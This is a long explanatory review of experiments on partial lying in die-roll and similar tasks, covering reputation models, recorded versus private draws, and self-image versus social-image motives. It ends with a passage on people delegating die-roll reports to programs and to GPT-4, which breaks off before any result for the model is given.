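Another possibility is that some participants did not realize the researchers could recover the computer's draw. They would have had the same reason as people in the unobserved version to disguise their lies. If others did realize it, this could explain why lying fell and why some partial lies remained. People may also have felt uncomfortable emptying the envelope, just as a few students in Zurich took less than the full amount when no die was involved.

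The experiment is too small to show which of these explanations is right. Only some of its 133 participants lied, and those who drew a 9 could not have lied partially because the only higher number was 10.

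## Experiments in which the true outcome is recorded

When a computer records each draw, researchers can count partial lies directly instead of inferring them from a surplus of reported 4s. But participants who know or suspect this may lie differently from people who roll a die in private. In some of the main experiments, researchers left participants to work out for themselves that the computer kept their draw. In one they told participants, and in another they recorded the rolls in secret.

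### Three ways for a lie to be big

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, distinguish three measures of a lie's size: the money it gains, the distance between the report and the truth, and how unlikely the claimed outcome was beforehand. Suppose ten equally likely numbers each pay their value in euros. Someone who draws a 3 and reports a 10 gains 7 euros, moves seven steps from the truth and claims an outcome that had a one in ten chance. If they report a 9 instead, the gain and the distance both shrink by one, but the chance stays the same. An ordinary task therefore can't show whether people hold back because of the money or because of the distance, or whether unlikely claims bother them at all.

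To distinguish between these explanations, Gneezy and colleagues had participants open one of ten boxes on a computer screen. In one version, the boxes held numbers, and higher numbers paid more. In another, the numbers were shuffled so that higher numbers no longer paid more, and reporting a number close to the true one could raise the payment a lot. In a third, the boxes held Lithuanian words, each with its own payment. No unfamiliar word is further from the truth than another, so someone who holds back only because they dislike reporting something far from what they saw has no reason to hold back in this version.

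The experimenter could look up what each participant had seen in the boxes. In the unobserved versions, participants drew a piece of paper and only they knew what was on it. Gneezy and colleagues also lowered the chance of the highest-paying outcome, which made a claim to have drawn it less likely to be true.

### Why only people with low draws lie

The model behind these experiments belongs to the same family as Khalmetski and Sliwka's. A person's utility is the money they receive, minus a direct cost of lying, minus a cost to their social identity, which depends on how honest they appear. For someone who sees outcome *i* and falsely reports outcome *k* in private, it can be written as

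utility = *v*ₖ − (*t* + *c*ᵢₖ) − *α* × *s*ₖ.

Here *v*ₖ is the payment for the report and *t* is a fixed lying cost, which differs between people. The term *c*ᵢₖ is any extra cost that depends on the size of the lie. The share of liars among people who report *k* is *s*ₖ, and *α* is how much a person minds being taken for a liar. An honest person has no lying cost but may still be suspected of lying, so their utility is *v*ᵢ − *α* × *s*ᵢ.

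In the model, some people who draw a number below a cutoff lie, and nobody who draws a number above it does. The reason is simplest to show without the extra cost *c*. As in Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, liars spread over the best-paying reports until all the reports they use are equally attractive, with a common value *W*. A person who draws a number worth more than *W* can make one of those reports honestly, so switching to another would gain them nothing and add a lying cost. A person who draws a number worth less than *W* can gain the difference by lying, and lies if their own lying cost is smaller than the difference.

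Invented numbers make this concrete. Take 300 people and ten equally likely outcomes that pay 1 to 10 euros. Let *α* be 4 euros, and spread the fixed lying cost evenly across people from 0 to 21 euros. In equilibrium, 10 people falsely claim a 9 and 30 falsely claim a 10. As 30 people really draw each number, a quarter of the 9s and half of the 10s are false:

- claiming a 9 is worth 9 − 4 × 0.25 = 8 euros
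- claiming a 10 is worth 10 − 4 × 0.50 = 8 euros.

The cutoff is therefore 8. People who draw a 1 will lie if their lying cost is below 7 euros, as it is for a third of them. People who draw a 7 will lie only if their cost is below 1 euro, and people who draw an 8, 9 or 10 will never lie. Adding up the liars at each draw gives 40, the number we started with.

If instead only one draw in 100 is a 10, and the other nine numbers are equally likely, three of the 300 people will draw a 10. If 30 others still claimed one, about 91% of the reported 10s would be false, and a false 10 would be worth only about 6.40 euros. Most liars do better by reporting a 9 or an 8.

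When the draw is recorded, a liar loses the full 4 euros whatever they claim, so the best lie is always a 10. That lie is worth only 6 euros before the lying cost, so fewer people lie.

| Version of the example | False 8s | False 9s | False 10s | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, all outcomes equally likely | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Private, a 10 comes up once in 100 draws | 7 | 24 | 6 | 37 |
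| Recorded, all outcomes equally likely | 0 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

### How the predictions fared

Gneezy and colleagues found, as predicted, that more participants lied partially when the experimenter could not observe the outcome than when the experimenter could verify it, and that partial lying increased when the highest outcome became less likely. The maximal lie was still the most common.

Researchers can infer only a minimum number of partial lies when draws are private, but they see every partial lie when draws are recorded. This difference can only make partial lies look less common in private, so it can't explain why they seemed more common there, as predicted.

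An aversion to lying that depends only on the money gained or the distance between the true and reported outcomes cannot explain why partial lying rose when the top outcome became rarer, because neither changed. But an unlikely claim might feel like a bigger lie even to someone who doesn't care what others think, which would produce the same shift. If so, the shift should be just as strong when the experimenter can see the draw and therefore knows, rather than suspects, who lied.

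The model also overstates the effect of recording the draw. With a fixed lying cost, it implies that partial lies should vanish. Crede and von Bieberstein's *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm* reports that partial lying fell sharply in the observed version of the study by Gneezy and colleagues, while maximal lying persisted. Some partial lying also remained in the recorded experiment by Abeler and colleagues.

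### Telling participants that the computer keeps the result

Crede and von Bieberstein suspected that some participants in those two studies had acted as if nobody could check. Neither study's instructions mentioned that the experimenter could look up the draw, and some participants may have found it convenient not to think about it. In the model, someone who thinks there is an even chance that the experimenter will look bears half the loss that certain exposure would bring and half the suspicion that the report would raise in private, so a 9 still looks somewhat better than a 10.

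To remove most of this doubt, they told participants that the computer would store the result but that nobody would check it before paying them. The experiment took place at the University of Paderborn in December 2017, at the end of another study, and used the Zurich payment rule in euros. In the control sessions, 56 people rolled a real die under a cup. In the other sessions, 84 people clicked a button to roll a digital one. Participants had to report their first roll but were asked to roll again at least once to check that the die worked.

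| Payment claimed (euros) | Private die | Stored digital die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a reported 6) | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 35.7% | 14.3% |

The average claim was 3.30 euros with the private die and 2.37 euros with the stored one. Honest reporting would produce an average of about 2.50 euros. A difference this large between the two distributions would arise by chance about four times in 1,000.

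The stored rolls confirm that the reports were evenly spread because people were honest, not by coincidence. Of the 84 participants, 78 reported their first roll correctly. Three others reported a higher number than they had rolled: one rolled a 2 and reported a 5, and two rolled a 1 and reported a 2 and a 3. The remaining three reported a lower number, but two of them had entered their second roll, so they probably remembered the wrong one. Crede and von Bieberstein's conclusion that partial and full lying disappeared is very nearly true.

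It is less clear that removing the doubt made the difference. No group in Paderborn rolled a digital die without being told about the storage. The control group differed from the other group in both the die and the privacy, so the evidence for an effect of the announcement comes from a comparison with experiments in other laboratories, which had ten outcomes and higher prizes. The evidence for partial lying in the control group is also weak. A quarter of its members claimed a 4, but with 56 people an excess of that size could be due to chance.

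Participants may also have worried about losing their payment, having to explain themselves or being barred from later studies, since the experimenters could link each report to a person. Crede and von Bieberstein count these as reputational costs and acknowledge that their design can't separate these worries from a plain dislike of looking dishonest. More people lied in the version by Abeler and colleagues, where nobody could link a lie to a name.

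Crede and von Bieberstein see their result as support for the model of Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg, in which people mind how much the audience thinks they gained by cheating. With the value of *θ* that fits the Zurich data, that model predicts complete honesty when everyone knows that the experimenter can see the roll. But the calibrated model by Abeler and colleagues predicts almost the same. In that model, when the audience can see the roll, someone who rolls the worst number lies about one time in six, someone who rolls the next worst lies about one time in twelve, and nobody else lies. This implies three or four maximal lies among 84 people. The experiment found one maximal lie and two partial lies, but the sample is too small to distinguish between the models on that basis.

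### Recording rolls in secret

Pascual-Ezama and colleagues wanted individual records from people who believed they weren't being recorded. In addition to the virtual coin task, used earlier as a check on the standard formula, they ran an experiment with a die and the Zurich payment rule in dollars. Participants rolled the die on their own phones, using either a website the researchers named or any similar one. They did not know that the researchers had built the named site and that it stored every roll with the time. The researchers matched these times to the reports.

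After exclusions, the sample had 81 students in a laboratory and 91 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The table leaves out people who rolled a 5 on their first roll, because they had nothing to gain by lying.

| What people did | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reported their first roll | 64% | 57% |
| Rolled a 6, rolled again and reported a number below 5 | 4% | 2.5% |
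| Kept rolling until they got a 5 | 10.5% | 5% |
| Rolled once and told a partial lie | 10.5% | 10% |
| Rolled once and falsely claimed a 5 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Never rolled and claimed less than a 5 | 0% | 13% |
| Never rolled and claimed a 5 | 6.5% | 10% |

Pascual-Ezama and colleagues call the people who kept rolling "cheaters non-liars", because they broke the rule about the first roll but reported a number that had really come up. If their reports count as lies, as in the other experiments, partial lies made up about 14% of all reports in the laboratory and 11% online. Both shares are several times the 3% in the calibrated model by Abeler and colleagues, and the gap is too large for the small samples to explain. This directly supports the earlier suspicion that the calibration understates partial lying.

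In these data, only about a quarter of the partial lies came from people who rolled more than once and reported the better result. Most came from people who saw one number and typed in another. Among people who rolled once and then lied, partial lies outnumbered maximal ones by about 16 to 6.

*Do Not Tell Me More; You Are Honest* replicated the classification in a much larger online study, with 1,582 workers on the same platform, and found more repeated rolling. Among workers whose first roll was not a 5, about 52% were honest, 9% rolled again and settled for less than a 5, and 9% kept rolling until they got a 5. Second rolls may therefore produce more of the partial lies than the first study suggests.

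### People who never roll

Unexpectedly, some participants skipped the roll. Claiming a 5 without rolling saves a few seconds and perhaps avoids the sight of a bad number. In the coin version, where a win paid an extra five dollars, 19% of the laboratory participants without a genuine win never flipped the coin, and another 17% flipped until they won. Online, the figures were 49% and 7%.

Some online workers never rolled and still claimed less than a 5. They had no true outcome, so they can't have been trying to stay close to it. They may have wanted a believable number or felt that a 5 would be greedy. Some may have typed a number without reading the instructions, but carelessness can't explain the non-rollers as a whole, because nearly half of them chose the best-paying of the six numbers.

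The researchers classified people as never having rolled if they reported a result within five seconds of receiving the instructions and had not visited the website, because they concluded that this left no time to roll anywhere else. They excluded anyone who took longer without visiting the site, since that person could have used a different site or a real die. This removed 22 of the 194 people in the die experiment and 28 of the 206 in the coin experiment. Some of them probably took more than five seconds to invent a result, in which case the table understates how many people never rolled.

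The laboratory data are odd too. Only five of the 76 students who rolled got a 5 on the first try, when about 13 would be expected. A fair die would give five or fewer in less than one in 100 such experiments. Dropping the people who used other websites doesn't obviously explain the shortfall, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with some caution.

The published categories account for all 81 people in the laboratory, and none of the categories is a downward lie. This supports the assumption that almost nobody underreports a private roll, an assumption that the recorded experiment by Abeler and colleagues could not test. But so few people rolled a 5 first that hardly anyone had the chance to turn down the top payment out of modesty.

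More people were honest with the die than with the coin, where only 41% of the laboratory participants without a genuine win, and 37% of those online, admitted it. This can be reconciled with the meta-analysis by Gerlach and colleagues, in which more people lied with dice. Their estimates concern people with the worst outcome, while the honest group here includes people who rolled a 3 or a 4 and had less to gain by lying. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues similarly argue that people give up less money by being honest with a die, because most honest people still earn something.

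### Does recording change the behavior it measures?

Openly recording the outcome removed nearly all lying in Paderborn, and subtler forms of recording also reduce it. *Observability and lying* (Fries, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) separately varied how well the experimenter could observe the draw and the report. Cheating fell as the draw became more observable, but making the reports more anonymous did not change the average report. People seem to respond more to whether a lie can be detected than to whether their name is on the report, as the results with envelopes in Zurich had suggested. The average could still have stayed the same if people shifted between partial and maximal lies.

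Because recording can mask other influences on lying, *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* recommends that online researchers use the version in which people choose a color in their minds. With that version, researchers can again estimate lying only for groups, and participants can't lie partially because the draw has only two outcomes (a match or no match).

The effect of being observed also depends on who the participants are and what the observer can do. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) gave members of a German household panel two tasks that differed in how observable a lie was. Men, and people who had lived in East Germany in 1989, showed a stronger aversion to lying when it was observable. In *When and why does observability increase honesty?*, Nieper, Beersma and colleagues (2025) found that observation made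 people more honest when the observers could gossip to someone who would later deal with the participant and could affect the participant's earnings. An experiment that records students' true outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to how much recording would matter in other settings.

Secret recording seems to avoid the problem, provided that people believe they are unobserved. About 27% of participants claimed a 5 in each of the two die-roll samples that Pascual-Ezama and colleagues recorded, close to the 30% who claimed the top number in the pooled private experiments. If many participants had suspected the website of recording them, fewer should have claimed a 5. But the method depends on misleading people about their privacy, so it would not work on anyone who had heard about it.

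Even a perfect record of who lied would not show people's motives. A person who reports honestly in a recorded task may dislike lying or only dislike being seen to lie, and comparing a group that reports in private with one that is observed gives only the average effect of being observed. *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig) proposes a paid task that measures the two motives separately for each person. Researchers could use this measure to test whether the people who tell partial lies in private are the ones who care most about looking honest, as the reputation models assume in different ways.

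## Who a partial lie is meant to convince

Someone who rolls a 2 and claims a 4 may want the experimenter to believe the claim, or may want to keep feeling fairly honest. In the reputation models, the audience can be either the experimenter or the person reporting, because the models specify only what the audience infers from a report. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi raised both possibilities in 2008 and connected them to research on moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral without being moral.

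A partial lie may be meant to convince other people, who see only the report, or the participant, who also knows the roll. A deliberate downward lie can impress only someone who doesn't know the truth, so it suggests that the participant wants to convince other people. A second roll that nobody else sees can't make a report look better to others, so if it changes what someone reports, it probably does so by easing their conscience.

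### When the truth looks too good

In *Lying to appear honest* (2020), Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso studied people whose true result was suspiciously good. In a game of chance with cash prizes, some participants privately received a very large number of wins. They reported fewer, which lost them money. Further studies showed that their worry about appearing dishonest was justified, because other people did suspect that very high reports were exaggerated.

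The same reluctance appeared when people imagined situations at work. *Do You Ever Lie to Appear More Honest?* (2020), from the charity BFHU, describes a study that asked 115 Israeli lawyers to imagine they had told a client to expect 60 to 90 billable hours. Lawyers said they would understate a total that was extremely favorable to them. In a mileage scenario, people who imagined they had driven 400 miles reported 384 on average, and 12% of them reported too few, according to SciTechDaily. If everyone else reported 400, those 12% claimed only about 267 miles on average. These answers were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to give up imaginary money than real money.

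A partial liar who inflates a bad result and a person who understates a lucky one may make the same report, one that pays fairly well and is easy to believe. But people have little reason to understate a single die roll, since the best number comes up one time in six and looks much less suspicious than a long run of wins.

Some people may understate a single roll anyway. *Disadvantageous lies in individual decisions* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2011) argues that a person will tell a downward lie if looking honest is worth more to them than the money from the truth or a profitable lie. The evidence includes a group of nuns who seemed to report lower numbers than they had rolled, but there were only twelve of them. Twelve honest people would roll each number twice on average, and in about one such group in nine, nobody would roll the top number. The result is interesting mainly because it shows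 that a very strong wish to look honest might lead people to report lower numbers.

### Two dice with different stakes

Barron's *Lying to appear honest* (2019) describes an experiment in Berlin that let participants look honest while giving up little money. Half of the 200 participants did an ordinary die-roll task that paid €2 per point, with nothing for a 6. The other half rolled a red die and a blue die together. Before rolling, they privately chose which die would pay €2 per point and which would pay 10 cents, again with nothing for a 6. They then wrote down both numbers.

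A participant could earn up to €10 from the €2 die but only 50 cents from the 10-cent die. Someone who wanted to lie about the €2 die could therefore report a low number on the 10-cent die, at almost no cost, to make the pair look like a mix of good and bad luck.

The reports fit this idea. Barron counted a 3, 4 or 5 as high and everything else as low, so half of honest reports should be high. Only 37% of people reported a high number on the 10-cent die, and a share that far from half would occur by chance about once in 80 experiments. Half of participants reported a high number on the €2 die and a low one on the 10-cent die, twice the share expected from honest reports.

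Simple models of reputation do not easily explain this result. About twice as many people reported a high number with a low one as reported two high numbers. An audience that knew this should have been more suspicious of the mixed pair, so people who reported it gave up money and looked worse. Barron suggests that people may feel two high numbers look dishonest however common they are, or that they may wrongly expect most others to claim two high numbers. The second explanation resembles the Zurich result, where many newcomers did not realize how often others falsely claimed a 4.

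Moral licensing, the tendency to feel entitled to a bad act after a good one, doesn't explain the result either. People who wanted to make up for one lie with one honest report would have told the truth about the 10-cent die.

But there is a simpler explanation for many of the low reports. Nobody else knew which die a participant had chosen as the €2 die, so participants could switch the two after seeing the numbers. Suppose someone chose red as the €2 die, then rolled a red 1 and a blue 5. An honest report earns €2.50. Pretending to have chosen blue earns €10.10, and both reported numbers really came up. The report for the 10-cent die is then too low, 1 instead of 5, but only as a side effect of the switch.

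A hypothetical example shows how common swapping could be. Of 100 people, about 25 should roll a low number on the €2 die and a high one on the other. Suppose 14 of them swap the two numbers when they report them. About 25 more should roll two low numbers. Suppose 12 of these people exaggerate the €2 die and report the other one honestly. Everyone else tells the truth.

| €2 die, 10-cent die | Everyone honest | Swapping example | Barron's participants |
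|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 25 | 51 | 50 |
| High, high | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Low, low | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Low, high | 25 | 11 | 11 |

The match is close partly because the 14 and the 12 were chosen to produce it, but it shows that these totals could arise without anybody giving up money to look honest. An experimenter could rule out swapping by having participants announce their €2 die before they roll.

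Swapping can't explain everything, because even if everybody had reported the better of their two numbers on the €2 die, only 25% would have reported a 4, and 37% did. So there was probably some partial lying on that die as well. The second die also seems to have made people less willing to claim the maximum, since only 21% reported a 5 on the €2 die, compared with 36% of the people who did the ordinary task.

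Barron also cites a market experiment by Tergiman and Villeval in which participants with more reason to protect their reputations told far fewer detectable lies but kept telling lies they could plausibly deny. But reputation affected earnings in that market, so the participants may have been protecting future income rather than their image.

### Paying for a believable prediction

Hao and Houser (2011), in *Honest Lies*, gave participants two decisions to separate the wish to look honest from the wish to be honest. Participants first predicted the roll of a four-sided die by assigning a probability to each number. They then rolled the die and were paid according to how accurate their prediction was. In one version, the experimenter checked the roll. In the other, participants rolled in private and reported the number themselves. The instructions told them this clearly and repeatedly before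 they made their predictions.

The payment rule rewarded confidence if it turned out to be right:

| Prediction for the four numbers | Payment if the first number comes up | Payment if another number comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | $15.63 | $15.63 |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | $19 | $14 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | $25 | $0 |

Someone who plans to lie should assign 100% to one number, report that number and collect $25. But predicting one roll of a fair die with certainty looks absurd unless the person intends to cheat. When the experimenter checked the roll, 69 of 70 people gave no number more than 50%, so Hao and Houser treated predictions up to that limit as looking honest.

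In the private version, 95% of predictions looked honest, and the predictions overall did not differ significantly from those in the checked version. Yet many people then lied about the roll. About a third had given every number a 25% chance, so they could gain nothing by lying. Of the other 52, 71% reported a number that paid them the most, compared with the 30% expected if everyone had reported honestly.

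People who reported the best-paying outcome had given up about a quarter of the maximum, or roughly $6, by first making a modest prediction. Hao and Houser conclude that almost everyone wants to look honest but only 44% have an intrinsic preference for honesty. They also conclude that people cheat as much as possible once they have made an honest impression, so partial lying comes mainly from concern about appearances.

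The 95% includes people who meant to tell the truth and so had no reason to predict 100%. Others may not have thought of lying until they had the die in front of them. The evidence is strongest for the people who later lied, though some of them may not have planned to.

The 44% is an estimate from only 52 people. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If a share *L* of people always claim the best-paying number and the rest report honestly, then

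*L* + 0.30 × (1 − *L*) = 0.71,

which makes *L* about 59% and leaves 41% honest. The 95% interval for the honest share runs from roughly 25% to 60%. It also matters what kinds of liar the model allows. Hao and Houser's best-scoring model contained honest people and maximal liars. A model in which the liars moved up only to the next payment level scored nearly as well and put the honest share at 34%. The data therefore favor maximal lying after a modest prediction, but not by much.

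A modest prediction may also protect a person's self-image. Writing down 40% instead of 100% lets someone decide later whether to lie, without having to admit to planning it. In a follow-up experiment, *Perceptions, Intentions, and Cheating*, Hao and Houser found that having to announce a possibly dishonest action in advance could deter people from taking it. Independent evaluators were also more likely to see an action as dishonest if the person had announced it first. Announcing a lie also makes it harder for the liar to treat it as a momentary lapse.

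### Lying a little and still feeling honest

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) gives the best-known explanation of partial lying that doesn't depend on an outside audience. According to its theory of self-concept maintenance, people like to think of themselves as honest and can tell a small lie without changing that view. They therefore cheat up to the point where they would have to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who solves seven grids in a matrix task might claim nine and feel that the extra two were nearly finished, but would find it harder to excuse claiming all twenty.

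This would produce partial lies even if nobody saw the report, and it would explain why people stop short when a bigger lie would be equally safe. But the theory doesn't predict where a person's limit is, so almost any amount of moderate cheating fits it. It needs support from predictions about what makes people cheat more or less.

One prediction was that people would cheat less if reminded of their moral standards. In the original experiment, some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments before the matrix task, and others ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, people who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer grids on average than those who had tried to recall books.

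In 2018, Verschuere and colleagues published a replication run in 25 laboratories. The main analysis used 4,674 participants from 19 of them. People who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. A reduction close to the original one is therefore very unlikely.

The Ten Commandments experiment was the theory's most famous piece of evidence, but after the replication it no longer gives us a reason to think that people limit their lies to protect a good opinion of themselves. The theory could still be true, since recalling a list of commandments may not make anyone think about their own honesty a few minutes later.

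### The excuse of a second roll

Better evidence for an inner audience comes from the extra rolls in many die-roll experiments. In *Justified ethicality* (Shalvi, Dana and colleagues, 2011), participants rolled a die under a cup and reported the result for money. Only the first roll counted, but some participants rolled twice more, supposedly to check that the die was fair. According to the review *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information*, these participants lied more than those who rolled once, and the pattern of their reports suggested that they were reporting the highest of their three numbers.

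The experimenter saw none of the rolls, so a reported 5 looks the same whether the person's second roll was a 5 or a 1. Rolling a 5 second doesn't make the report more believable to anyone else. But it may make the lie feel smaller to the person telling it, because they did roll a 5, though not on the roll that counted.

This excuse can produce many partial lies. Suppose everyone reports the best of three rolls of an ordinary die. There are 216 equally likely sequences:

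- In 91 (42%), no later roll beats the first, so the report is true.
- In 55 (25%), the first roll is below 6 and a 6 comes up later, so the report is a maximal lie.
- In 70 (32%), a later roll beats the first but no 6 comes up, so the report is a partial lie.

About 28% of all reports would then be 5s, even though nobody chose a 5 to avoid suspicion.

When people roll a die in private, their reports can't show whether a particular person passed off a later roll as the first. A British study described by the British Psychological Society avoided this problem by giving people imaginary sequences of rolls and asking what they would report as the first. They were far more likely to falsely claim a 6 if one appeared second or third. This supports the link between seeing a number and being willing to report it, though nobody earned or lost money by their answers.

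The extra roll doesn't rule out other people as an audience, since "I rolled a 5" may be easier to say if it is literally true when someone later asks about the experiment. The excuse also explains only some partial lies, because most of the partial liars whom Pascual-Ezama and colleagues secretly recorded had rolled just once.

### A camera on the liar or a face on the screen

In *The influence of self and social image concerns on lying*, Bašić and Quercia (2022) tried to strengthen each concern separately. Their first experiment, at the University of Bonn, had 531 participants who rolled a die under a cup and earned one euro less than the number they reported. One group saw live video of their own faces on the screen, which was meant to make them more conscious of themselves. Another group saw live video of a second participant, who could see their faces and reports but not the die. The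 control group saw an old recording of a well-known German news presenter, so that every group saw a face on the screen.

The second experiment used video calls with 306 people, who rolled a virtual die on a phone or tablet and typed the result into the chat. The experimenter watched every participant throughout the call but could not see the roll. The only planned difference between conditions was whose face filled the participant's screen.

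The last column of the table converts the average reports into standardized reports, with 0 for honesty and 1 for the maximum.

| Experiment | Face on the screen | People | Average report | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | News presenter | 188 | 4.70 | 0.48 |
| Laboratory | The participant | 189 | 4.62 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory | A live observer | 154 | 4.34 | 0.34 |
| Video call | The participant | 155 | 4.40 | 0.36 |
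| Video call | The experimenter | 151 | 3.99 | 0.20 |

In the laboratory, an observer lowered the average report by 0.36 points compared with the news presenter. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 26. Seeing one's own face lowered the average report by only 0.08 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the video calls, people reported 0.41 points less when they saw the experimenter than when they saw themselves. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

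Neither the observer nor the experimenter could tell whether a report was true. In most earlier experiments on being observed, the experimenter could find out the actual draw. Bašić and Quercia show that an audience can reduce lying even when it can only guess who is lying. They also surveyed 100 people near the university, who thought that higher reports were more likely to be lies. These people were less willing to trust, lend money to, employ or share a flat with someone who had reported a high number. A liar who worries about such judgments has a reason to report a number below 6.

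The evidence against self-image is weaker than the evidence for social image. The published p-values imply a 95% interval for the effect of seeing one's own face that runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.25, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the observer's. The group that saw their own faces and the group with an observer also differed by only 0.28 points, a gap that could arise by chance about one time in ten.

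The camera may not have made people think much about themselves, either. Some participants later completed 30 unfinished sentences, such as "I was happiest when...". Those who had seen their own faces wrote about themselves in 46% of the sentences, compared with 43% in the control group, a small but statistically significant difference. Similar videos did make people behave more morally in other experiments, so Bašić and Quercia suggest that lying about a die may barely threaten people's self-image when the only victim is the experimenter.

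The video calls allow a more direct comparison because the same people were watching and knew the same things in both groups. But neither group saw a neutral screen, so the experimenter's face may have reduced lying, or seeing oneself may have distracted people from the fact that someone was watching.

Neither experiment shows directly what happened to partial lies, because the main comparisons used average reports. The average falls whether a liar switches from reporting a 6 to reporting the truth or to reporting a 5. In Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, a stronger concern for reputation leads to both kinds of switch.

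### Why anonymity changed so little in Zurich

A concern for self-image would explain why double anonymity made so little difference to partial lying in Zurich, because participants still knew what they had rolled and what they had taken. Some had probably also seen a 4 on a later roll and could use it as an excuse.

The Bonn results suggest another explanation, that other people do influence lying but anonymity removes very little of their influence. In Bonn, the experimenters received the reports in all three laboratory groups, and lying fell when participants could also see someone watching them. In Zurich, nobody watched participants decide what to take, even without double anonymity. They may have hardly thought about the experimenters matching envelopes to people later. If so, removing that possibility would change little.

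People may also want an observer to think well of whoever made the report, even if the observer will never know who that was. That would fit the finding by Fries, Gneezy and colleagues that making reports more anonymous did not change the average report. The Zurich comparison was too small to rule out a sizable effect of anonymity.

The experiments give stronger evidence that partial liars want to convince other people than that they want to convince themselves. People with suspiciously many wins gave up money to look honest, and participants in Bonn lied less in front of an observer who could not catch them. The best evidence that partial liars want to convince themselves comes from the extra-roll experiments. The Ten Commandments effect failed to replicate, and showing participants their own face had no clear effect.

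But these experiments mostly measure how much people lie, and a motive that reduces lying may not be the one that makes a liar report a 5 instead of a 6. A better test would secretly record the rolls and vary both how many times people roll and whether someone is watching. If partial liars mainly want to convince others, a larger share of the lies should be partial when someone is watching. If they mainly need an excuse for themselves, they should usually lie by reporting a number they have just seen on the die.

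## Die-roll reports delegated to language models

People who want the money from a false report but don't want to make one themselves can leave the reporting to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on this kind of delegation. In the first two of the four main studies, people gave instructions to simple programs. In the other two, they wrote instructions for language models and for other people.

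### Rules, examples and goals

Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents and ten reported 6s earned 60. The first study had 597 participants. A control group typed in the reports themselves, and three other groups delegated the reports to a program in different ways:

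- **Rules:** participants stated which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- **Examples:** participants chose one of three sets of earlier reports for the program to learn from. The reports were honest in one set, sometimes too high in another and always 6 in the third. Each set showed ten rolls but only five reports, which left some doubt about what the program would do.
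- **Goals:** participants turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then raised randomly chosen reports until they added up to a target between 35 and 60.

In the second study, which had 801 participants, people in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves. About half delegated, and the results below include only those who did. The two studies had very similar results.

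| Method of reporting | Honest | Cheated partly or fully |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reported themselves | 95% | 5% |
| Rules | about 75% | about 25% |
| Examples | about 50% | about 50% |
| Goals | about 15% | about 85% |

A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, adds that between a third and a half of the dishonest people in the goals group cheated as much as possible. So roughly 28% to 44% of the whole group cheated fully, and 42% to 59% cheated partially.

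Köbis and colleagues classified each person by all ten reports together, and counted anyone who claimed more than 35 cents without reporting ten 6s as a partial cheater. Someone could therefore be a partial cheater without telling a partial lie, for example by telling one maximal lie, reporting a 3 as a 6, and reporting the other nine rolls honestly.

The design of the dial also affects the shares. One of its seven settings counted as honest and five counted as partial cheating, so people who turned it at random would be classed as honest 14% of the time and as partial cheaters 71%. The honest share of about 15% is therefore weak evidence that people in this group were determined to cheat. The share at the maximum setting is better evidence, since it was at least twice what random choices would produce.

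### Why people cheated more through a program

Köbis and colleagues argue that the examples and the dial let people cause cheating without explicitly asking for it, which makes it easier to keep a good opinion of themselves. Agne Kajackaite, who was not involved in the study, similarly explained in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* that lying hurts people's self-image, but nudging someone else to lie for them may hurt it less. An aversion to lying would have the same effect, because a person who turns a dial never says anything false.

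Fear of exposure is a less likely explanation. The researchers could see every roll and every choice in all four groups, so a participant who chose "maximize profit" was as visible to them as one who typed ten 6s. This visibility probably helps explain why 95% of the control group were honest. In Paderborn, where participants knew the computer stored their rolls, 93% reported correctly.

Two results fit the explanation less well. First, honesty fell by about 20 percentage points in the rules group, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected, although writing a rule that turns a 2 into a 6 is as explicit as typing the 6. Second, they had predicted that more people would delegate when they could use examples or a dial, but about half did so with every method. If people badly wanted an excuse, more of them should have delegated when the method provided one.

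People may also take a dial marked "maximize profit" as a sign that the experimenters consider profit an acceptable aim. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" did not change the results, but the new labels still presented the choice as a trade-off between profit and something else.

### Written instructions for people and for GPT-4

In the third study, 390 people wrote one set of instructions for a chatbot and another for a human agent. Afterwards they stated which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. By this measure, people wanted honesty in about 75% of the instructions, partial cheating in 10% and full cheating in 15%. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

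Some requests were hard to classify. One participant told the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent readers who saw only the text judged about a quarter of all instructions to be requests for partial cheating, more than twice the share the writers reported.

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The human agents could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money, whereas GPT-4 had no financial incentive.

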